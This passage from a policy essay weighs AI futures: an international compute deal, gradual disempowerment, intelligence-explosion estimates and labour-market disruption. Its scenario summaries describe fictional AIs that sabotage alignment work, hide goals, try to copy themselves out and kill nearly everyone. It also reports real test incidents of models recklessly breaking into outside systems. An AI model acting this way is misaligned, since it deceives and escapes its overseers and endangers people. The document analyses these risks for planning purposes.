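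The final mechanism is "mutually assured compute destruction". Nearly all American data centres are in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China's are in Canada, within American reach. If either country starts racing again, the other destroys its rival's data centres.

Alexander argues against waiting longer than about a decade because arms agreements tend to collapse, a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips could eventually succeed, and better technology will make dangerous AI easier to train on hardware that is easy to hide.

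Plan A is slow only compared with what it replaces. Its economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, whereas the economy in Augmented Growth could expand by as much as a third over the whole decade. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a public dividend.

The group describes the plan as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It doesn't expect governments to adopt the deal, but it intends its account of what would follow as a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together, these estimates imply about a 4 to 17 percent chance of reaching a good outcome this way. In an earlier set of plans, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent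 with ten years of strong international cooperation and 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort (Greenblatt, 2025).

### Objections to Plan A

Much of the criticism concerns politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that access to American research and time to catch up would attract Beijing but make the deal unacceptable in Washington. The AI Futures Project replies that China's leaders will want a deal once they see how weak their position is. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) questions whether they will think it is weak, since China is perhaps eight months behind in AI models but leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to agree. That's true, but both countries need to want a deal at the same time. In August,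 Lifland and colleagues suggested that it may be better to start with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement later. They think this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less advanced.

The same essay points out that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents bargain and shout until they agree. Countries might hesitate to put their economies within a rival's reach if disputes are settled this way. The author replied that the team would welcome a better system, and that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present. That may be right, but it doesn't give either president much reason to sign.

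Tom Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), worries that if the deal collapses, an intelligence explosion could be much faster. The plan restrains software but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. On the group's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. One reader objected that some experiments take time however many chips are available, so these figures are probably too extreme.

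The group's answer to the problem is the threat to destroy data centres. Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out, because it would lose its own data centres in return, along with the factories and robots that make up most of its economy. Davidson leans towards limiting hardware and letting software advance slowly, although the more efficient software might reason in ways that people can't read. Davidson still sympathises with the plan overall.

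Other critics worry that if most of the economy runs on AI, governments that can monitor AI data centres can monitor almost everything. The authors reply that the American government could already look inside data centres if it wanted to, and that Plan A lets the public and other countries see the research too. They add that the plan would still work with much stronger privacy for users. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nothing in the plan guarantees that governments would keep those protections.

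Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reaction appears in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), expects people and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers, and would prefer a complete shutdown. *AI 2040* rejects a shutdown on the grounds that it would be unstable and hard to get countries to accept. But one of its authors concedes, in a discussion on the Alignment Forum, that AIs wise enough to take over humanity's remaining problems may be very difficult to make.

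### Slow does not mean safe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and votes and consumer choices lose some of their influence. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, since a firm that refuses to automate loses business and a country that refuses falls behind. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that need fewer workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that would restrain them.

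The Government Office for Science describes something similar in its Transformation Economy scenario, where AI is about as capable as in Augmented Growth and scores 4 for security. People keep the final say on major decisions, but they override AI less and less and gradually lose influence.

One reply is that a slow takeoff leaves time to notice the problem, and that aligned AIs could help. Plan A describes trustworthy AI forecasters that warn voters where a policy will lead. But people may see a problem and still be unable to coordinate against it, and an AI aligned with a company will help that company. Another reply is that people can live well without jobs if they receive a share of the wealth. Plan A provides this share through its dividend, and aims to stop any one company or country from dominating AI. But the dividend would depend on governments continuing to pay people whose labour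 they no longer needed.

Kulveit and colleagues identify a plausible mechanism but can't show how strong it would be. The threat is smaller in Augmented Growth, where employers still need workers, than in Plan A, where hardly anyone works. Plan A could therefore leave people more exposed to a gradual loss of control, even though it is designed to prevent a sudden one.

### What the scenario rewards

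In a slow aligned takeoff, preparations that take years to produce results are worth making. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulation now while building the expertise to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This works if governments have time to respond after the evidence appears. A slow takeoff also gives long alignment projects time to succeed, and leaves time to improve electricity grids and build tools for checking compliance with international standards. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, and Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

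Some emergency preparations would be wasteful in this scenario, such as a crash programme to seize AI companies or a broad ban adopted before anyone knew which systems were dangerous. Plan A would be an expensive mistake if progress were going to be slow anyway, and Zvi thinks people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it. Retraining is harder to judge. In Augmented Growth, a programme that teaches accountants to supervise AI agents could remain useful for decades. In Plan A, most of those accountants would be out of work by the mid-2030s, and the money would do more good if it were added to the dividend.

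## What would a fast uncertain takeoff look like?

A fast uncertain takeoff would leave governments months rather than years to respond. Whether it could happen depends mainly on the strength of a feedback loop in AI research, which economists have recently tried to measure.

### The research loop

Human researchers think of ways to improve an AI model, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Once AI can do this work, a company can run thousands of automated researchers on its own chips. If they find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many, and the larger group looks for the next improvement.

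The loop doesn't require customers, so a company can run it on models it has never released. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object that this doesn't follow, because ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of deleting duplicated text from training data, which developers can do only once. Self-improvement speeds up only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires.

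### When the loop speeds up

Researchers express this condition with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do.

Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the workforce also doubles whenever efficiency does. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the later ones take the following times.

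| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | about 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 5.7 months | 5.5 months | about 4 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | just over 2 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 1.5, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 29 months, though real software would reach some limit first.

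The starting speed matters as well as r. If automating research immediately cut the doubling time from 6 months to 1, software would become eight times as efficient in a little over 4 months before progress slowed, even with r at 0.7. With r at 1.07 and no such jump, progress would accelerate but still take years.

### Estimates of r

Tadepalli compares the published estimates. Eth and Davidson (2025) and Davidson and Houlden (2025) made theirs for Forethought, a research organisation, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) made theirs in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used the history of chess programs.

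| Estimate | Central value | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson | None | 1 to 4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Cost of running language models |

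Most of these ranges extend to both sides of 1, so they don't show whether the loop would speed up or slow down. Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect, and Tadepalli finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The choice of estimate greatly affects r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, that would make r about 2.1.

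Tadepalli also argues that r is incomplete. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so adds a second condition on the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If that share grows too slowly, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, however cheap the automated tasks become. If AI learns new tasks without becoming cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

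Each condition holds only if its value is above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, but it suggests that nobody should confidently rule one out.

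These calculations concern where the loop could lead, but at present it doesn't seem to be sustaining itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, by about 4.5 points. For research productivity to double too, each point must make AI research roughly 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though it seems to be rising.

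### What could hold it back

AI research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only 10 percent of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Tadepalli's model does not include experiments, so the 49 percent figure does not reflect this bottleneck.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs to show how much a compute bottleneck could matter. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input eventually limits total output. With ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

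Even if this bottleneck capped the speed-up at 30-fold, a year's progress would take only 12 days, which almost anyone would call fast. But the cap is very sensitive to ρ. If researchers and computing power start with equal weight in the formula, the cap is 32-fold when ρ is −0.2, 4-fold at −0.5 and only 2-fold at −1.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and the answer depends on how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are informative, better researchers can choose them more carefully, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. If experiments must be as large as the leading models, extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

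There is some reason to expect the second case. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) raises the possibility that much of the measured efficiency gain came from better data and from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. If so, past progress depended more on growing computing power than the estimates of r suggest, and a large AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would achieve less.

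Coordination could be another limit. In a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and recombine the results, and that this may cap progress even after full automation.

Physical processes such as building chip factories and running clinical trials would probably slow AI's effects on the outside world more than they would slow the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most economically valuable work. They also expect growth spurts. Software that runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can double its efficiency only once, so a company might make very fast progress for a few months and then stall.

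### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast takeoff month by month. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario mostly extends existing trends for 2025 and 2026, but they consider it much less predictable from 2027, when AI speeds up its own development.

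The leading company is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In early 2026, its AI assistants multiply the speed of its algorithmic progress by 1.5. By January 2027, a model called Agent-2 has raised the multiplier to 3. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, but China steals it a month later. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman coder, but the multiplier rises only to 4 because other parts of research don't speed up as much. It reaches 10 in June and 50 in September, when 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's progress every week. By December, AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

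The scenario's multiplier of 50 allows for a shortage of computing power, and would have been higher without one. It is still above the ceiling in Forethought's example. Someone who accepts a ρ of −0.2 has to reject it, though a multiplier of 30 would probably leave the plot much the same.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where the trainers could check it. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to the model improves its work on some alignment problems, which suggests it had been sabotaging that work. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. A committee of company managers and officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with only circumstantial evidence against it and a Chinese competitor two months behind.

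In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, people remain in control. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way that people could keep control from the same starting point. They don't recommend either ending as a plan.

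In November 2025, the authors also added a note to AI 2027 to correct a common misreading of its title. When they published the story, 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because a forecast may have a long tail. Someone could give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029. One author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 just for the superhuman coder. The authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, so they might take ten weeks or five years, and five years would be a slow takeoff.

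### Take-Off

The Government Office for Science places its Take-Off scenario two years later. From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As in *AI 2027*, automated research drives the acceleration, the United States is narrowly ahead of China, and the leading system hides goals acquired in training. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server.

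The two scenarios share so many details that the British team probably drew on the earlier story. In both, for example, AI companies pay people to record themselves doing tasks that the models do poorly. A planner therefore shouldn't treat the resemblance as independent agreement.

The differences are more useful. In Take-Off, the British scenario, economic growth reaches the levels of the boom after the Second World War, while in *AI 2027* the robot economy of 2028 doubles in about a year or less. Unemployment in Take-Off rises above recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. A ministry can test a benefits system or a tax plan against these conditions. Take-Off also stops in 2030, with the misaligned system in charge of critical infrastructure and the worst harm still only a possibility, so policymakers still have something to do.

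### What nobody would know

In both scenarios, the reader knows the AI is misaligned, but people living through a takeoff wouldn't. Planners should also test a version in which the AI is trustworthy but nobody can prove it. Stopping would then delay medical advances and might give a rival the lead, for no benefit. A plan that looks good only when the AI is known to be lying is of little use to a committee that has to vote without knowing.

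Evidence from real systems is mixed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

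These incidents show that a capable system can cause trouble outside its test environment when people make an ordinary mistake and the system carries on regardless. They don't support the idea that current models have secret long-term plans like Agent-4's. The finding about concealment is reassuring only as far as Anthropic's methods could have detected concealment, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that newer models are harder to monitor. It is also hard to judge from four incidents how often such failures happen.

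Even if the systems are under control, it may be unclear who controls them. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and the leading companies directs millions of AI workers and makes the most important military procurement decisions. In *AI 2027*, the White House worries that OpenBrain's aims may differ from the country's. Spies in that story also steal a copy of Agent-2 in under two hours, after which Washington no longer controls every copy.

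People outside the laboratory might not know that a takeoff had begun. In Take-Off, the public uses systems about six months behind the best ones. At ten times the normal rate of progress, that delay amounts to five years of algorithmic research. In *AI 2027*, Britain's testers are left out because OpenBrain promised to share models before "deployment" and defined the word to exclude internal use.

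Outsiders already have a version of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers. Tadepalli's main estimate of efficiency progress comes from the prices of open models, because the companies don't publish equivalent figures for their best systems.

### What has to exist beforehand

*AI 2027* puts nine months between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence, and the government spends much of that time catching up. Officials don't start planning for a rogue AI, and diplomats don't consider what an arms control treaty might look like, until August, when research is running at 25 times its normal speed. New security clearances take up to two months. Outside evaluators receive Agent-3-mini, a smaller version for the public, one week before its release. By the end of December, people have probably lost their last chance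 to keep control of AI.

Any preparation that takes more than a few months must therefore be in place before the takeoff starts. Companies need strong enough protection against theft before they have a model worth stealing. Outside inspectors need access to unreleased models, under rules that count internal use as deployment. Somebody also needs the legal authority to stop a company from using its own model. They should decide in advance what evidence would justify doing so, because a committee that first discusses the question during a race will be under great pressure to continue. In the story, the safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor. The company can do this only if it has kept an older system that it trusts more and has the computing power to run it.

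Monitoring has to be ready too. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow for AI that could transform society in the late 2020s. They want laboratories to start measuring the automation of their own research now, in standard formats they could later share. One trigger they suggest for rethinking plans is AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. A growth spurt could set off such a trigger and then fade, so the first response should be easy to reverse, such as a temporary pause in internal use while inspectors investigate.

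Regulation might be another way to stop the loop from accelerating. At the central estimate in Tadepalli's model, regulators would need to lower the returns to efficiency research by only about 6 percent. But they would first have to know how fast efficiency was improving inside the companies, and existing estimates disagree more about that than about any other input to the model.

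## What if social disruption comes first?

An AI system can do exactly what its owner asks and still hurt people who had no say in it. Suppose an insurance company gives its claims work to AI, which handles the claims accurately and cheaply. The claims staff still lose their jobs, the government loses the tax on their wages, and the cafés near the office lose customers. A country can easily absorb these losses when one company does this, but it may not cope if thousands do the same within a year or two.

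### Why wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but ranks far above adding up a column of numbers, which takes a machine almost no computing power. As computers improve, the limit of what machines can do moves up the ranking. Either a machine or a person can do the tasks below the limit, but only a person can do those above it.

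The economy needs some of every task, much as a restaurant gains little from faster cooking if nobody brings the food to the tables. So when automation makes the economy more productive, the work machines can't do becomes more valuable, which raises wages. But automation also pushes people into a shrinking set of tasks, where competition with each other lowers their wages.

With the paper's assumption about how poorly one task substitutes for another, and as long as labour is scarce, output is:

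Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is the amount of labour, and A is general productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour and machines doing about 61 percent of tasks. If nobody added capital, further automation would have the following effects, with output and wages both set to 100 at the start.

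| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 percent | 100 | 100 | 66 percent |
| 70 percent | 119 | 83 | 46 percent |
| 80 percent | 131 | 44 | 22 percent |
| 82 percent | 131 | 36 | 18 percent |

While machines can do less than about 58 percent of tasks, more automation would raise wages. At 82 percent, wages have collapsed, although almost a fifth of tasks still require people. There are so many people for each of those tasks that some have to go back to work that machines can do, where they earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

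Companies would respond to automation by investing in more machines, which would make labour scarce again and push wages up. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Workers can lose this race even if machines never learn to do everything. If there is always a long tail of harder tasks, then under the paper's parameter values wages keep rising as long as machines take over less than about 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and eventually collapse if automation is faster.

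The model's results differ widely across the three paths Korinek asked governments to prepare for. In the business-as-usual path, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at roughly 2 percent. The other two paths lead to AGI, which here means AI that can do every task a person can, a stricter definition than AI that can do most cognitive work. If AGI arrives in 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. If it arrives in five years, wages collapse after about three.

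Korinek and Suh also simulate a fourth path, in which AI quickly automates a large block of work, such as office jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. This path never reaches AGI, but wages still collapse and begin to recover only around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A slump that long would take up a large part of a worker's career.

### What the wage collapse depends on

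Both AGI paths assume that there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there isn't, and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. Both paths also assume that employers automate whatever they can. A society might instead keep people as judges, priests or lawmakers. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even after AI was able to do everything. Korinek adds that regulation, slow-moving organisations and chip shortages could delay automation.

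Korinek and Suh also assume that new occupations, which many economists expect to replace the old ones, are new combinations of old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what result to aim for, writes an instruction, reads the output and judges it, all of which people did long before generative AI. In the model, a new occupation therefore protects wages only if it includes tasks that machines still can't do.

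Some extensions of the model make the outlook worse. If resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even on the business-as-usual path. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars may earn more and more while most people's labour loses its value. But if AI also speeds up innovation, wages benefit along with everything else.

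The basic model has one household that does all the work and owns all the machines, so whatever it loses in wages comes back as profit. Most real households own few shares and depend on wages. The model can therefore explain why wages might fall during a boom, but it can't show who would become poor or whether people would stop spending.

### When the profits go abroad

In its Transformation Economy scenario, the Government Office for Science considers who receives the money. AI is no more capable than in Augmented Growth, where employment holds up, but it is much cheaper to run, and companies that automate quickly force their competitors to follow. From 2029, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. British unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, often for less money. In many sectors, companies nearly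 stop hiring juniors, so they run short of experienced experts as the older ones leave.

Two American companies supply the AI systems that most people use. When a British bank replaces analysts with AI, money it used to pay in British salaries goes to an American supplier. Britain also relies on data centres elsewhere in Europe, because its electricity is expensive and its planning rules delay construction. The Treasury collects less income tax just as it has to spend more on benefits. Consumers cut their spending so much that they cancel out almost all the growth AI should have brought.

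The officials expect the labour market to adjust eventually, as people move into care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages. Unemployment might then stabilise, but many people would be permanently worse off. The scenario is specific to Britain. The United States would face the same layoffs, but it could tax the AI companies' profits. A country that relies on selling office work abroad could do worse than Britain.

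### Citrini's crisis of 2028

Lost wages could do more damage if they set off a chain reaction, because "one person's spending becomes another person's income", as Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) puts it. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) imagines such a reaction. Citrini, an investment newsletter publisher, wrote the piece with the investor Alap Shah as a memo dated June 2028 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, is 38 percent below its peak.

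In the story, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs in the same way. Weak demand would normally stop companies from investing, but here they keep investing in AI because it saves them money. One company used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI, so its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by 14 percent.

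The losses hit high earners, and the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending. A product manager who made $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, competing with people who were already struggling. Software companies default on their loans, some of which life insurers hold. People with excellent credit start to have trouble with their mortgages. Federal tax receipts fall 12 percent below projections, and workers' share of national output drops from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent. India, which exports more than $200 billion of IT services a year, loses contracts to AI coding agents, and the rupee falls 18 percent in four months.

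Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Its central argument, as summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), is that higher productivity lowers prices and raises profits, and that people spend, invest or pay tax on those profits. Total demand would collapse only if the owners of capital left the money idle.

This is a serious problem for Citrini's version of the chain reaction. The company in the example pays its staff $30 million less, but half of that goes to AI suppliers and the other half to its owners or customers, who can spend it. Displacement weakens growth in one of the British officials' scenarios, Transformation Economy, but in another, Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing fast while millions are out of work.

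Citadel's argument is weaker against the part of the story about debt, because shareholders' gains don't help a former product manager pay a mortgage. If enough people who borrowed against good salaries lost them at the same time, lenders could suffer heavy losses even while total income was rising. They might then cut credit to everyone, which could reduce spending.

### How markets reacted

Citrini published the memo on Sunday 22 February 2026. The next day, the S&P 500 fell by 1 percent and the Dow Jones index by 1.7 percent. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the day's losses to President Trump's latest tariffs and to fears about companies that AI might undercut, and doesn't mention Citrini. Fortune (2026) attributes them to both the tariffs and the memo.

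Individual share prices are more informative, because the memo named companies. DoorDash and American Express, which both do badly in the story, each fell by more than 6.5 percent, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Tariffs don't obviously explain why a food delivery app and a credit card company fell so much further than the market.

IBM's 13 percent fall, its worst day since 2000, is weaker evidence. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) lists it among the reactions to the memo, but the Bloomberg report links it to Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

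The wider market recovered a day later. The economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he writes that the memo may have contributed to the fall but warns that the causes of a single day's movements are hard to know.

Finance professors were mostly uncertain whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services within five years would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar staff, according to a poll reported in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Weighted by respondents' confidence, 10 percent agreed, 29 percent disagreed and 61 percent were uncertain. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago objected that large organisations can't change nearly as quickly as Citrini assumes.

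### Backlash and distrust

In Transformation Economy, the public splits into people who profit from AI and people who have lost their jobs to it. Large protests break out, and AI becomes the decisive political issue. In Citrini's story, demonstrators block the entrances of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks while politicians argue over how to help displaced workers.

A backlash doesn't require mass unemployment, however. In Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science scenario with the fewest job losses, populist parties still campaign against AI. Some hospitals and schools avoid it, partly because of public opposition. This protects jobs, but patients and pupils miss some of the benefits.

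Slow Burn is also the clearest example of controllable AI damaging trust. Its systems are fairly secure, but hostile governments use AI agents to hold persuasive conversations with huge numbers of voters before elections. The agents do what those governments want. Fabricated videos and reports regularly spread false accounts of major events. In the similar but less secure Open Frontier scenario, AI-generated content causes several international incidents.

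This kind of damage makes the economic problems harder to solve. A government that wants to raise taxes to support displaced workers has to convince voters that the layoffs are real and that the money will reach the right people. That will be hard if many voters assume that any statistic or interview might be fake.

### What the labour market shows so far

The evidence up to early 2026 points to losses among young workers in some occupations, without large displacement across the economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best evidence of harm. It uses records from the largest American payroll company to compare workers of different ages in occupations that AI could affect to different degrees. Since generative AI came into wide use, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the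 less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs.

They controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, so a bad few years for technology companies can't easily explain the result. They also found that the losses occurred mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors in these occupations, but the pattern is what we would expect if AI were replacing them. It also resembles the collapse in junior recruitment in Transformation Economy.

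In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing across the whole American workforce and compared this with the years after computers and the internet arrived. It found no discernible disruption 33 months after the release of ChatGPT. The two studies are compatible, because young people in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Both predate the AI agents of 2026.

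Lichtenberg reports more recent figures from Citadel, in which job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were 11 percent higher in early 2026 than a year before. This is some evidence against Citrini's claim that such jobs were about to disappear. Daily use of generative AI at work was also "unexpectedly stable" in a national survey. But advertisements measure how many people companies want to hire, not how many they employ, and the total could rise while companies advertised fewer junior posts.

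Some evidence suggests that income is moving from workers to owners. The Bank of America Institute found in February 2026 that recent productivity gains had gone largely to profits while labour's share of American output fell. But by Citrini's own figures, that share had already dropped from 64 percent in 1974 to 56 percent in 2024, so AI can't have caused most of the decline.

### New work, slow adoption and speed

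Citadel expects the economy to absorb the shock, as it has absorbed earlier ones. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. Productivity rose, but people wanted more and better things, and providing those things gave others work. Companies also take time to adopt new technology, and much work depends on physical presence, personal relationships or someone being legally responsible.

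Citrini Research replies that earlier inventions created jobs that only people could do, while AI keeps getting better at the jobs displaced workers would move to. A programmer can't simply become a manager of AI agents if AI can do that job too. This argument is good for office work but weaker for nursing or plumbing, at least until robots improve. Many former office workers could move into those jobs, though the extra competition would tend to lower the pay.

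Citadel also argues that if companies tried to automate everything at once, demand for computing power would push up its price until employing people was cheaper. This could slow automation, but if AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same chips could do nine times as much work after two years.

Even if enough new jobs eventually appear, the speed of the change matters. Suppose AI displaces a fifth of all workers, and each needs six months to find another job. If this happens over 20 years, 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each year, which raises unemployment by about half a percentage point. If it happens over two years, 10 percent lose their jobs each year, which raises unemployment by about five points. The real increase would probably be larger, since finding a job takes longer when many other people are looking.

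History also suggests that workers can wait a long time to benefit from economic growth. In Britain, output per person grew in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described it at the time. Lichtenberg cites it as a possible middle course between Citadel's view and Citrini's, in which the economy keeps growing, as Citadel expects, but most workers see little of the benefit for decades.

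### Disruption with a takeoff or a delay

Social disruption could accompany any of the other futures. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but the Government Office for Science scores them 1 and 3 out of 5 for job losses. In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, but companies can download cheap models and adapt them, so technology, finance and professional services firms lay off juniors and some middle managers. A government that expected AGI to be delayed could therefore still face considerable disruption. In Take-Off, which scores 5, mass unemployment coincides with a loss of control over AI.

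Disruption could also make the other problems worse. In Open Frontier, the leading AI companies lose value in 2028 and cut back on safety research just as powerful models are spreading. A government facing mass protests and falling tax revenue would find it harder to negotiate an agreement like Plan A. In a fast takeoff, officials could spend much of the few months available to them dealing with layoffs.

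## What if AGI is delayed?

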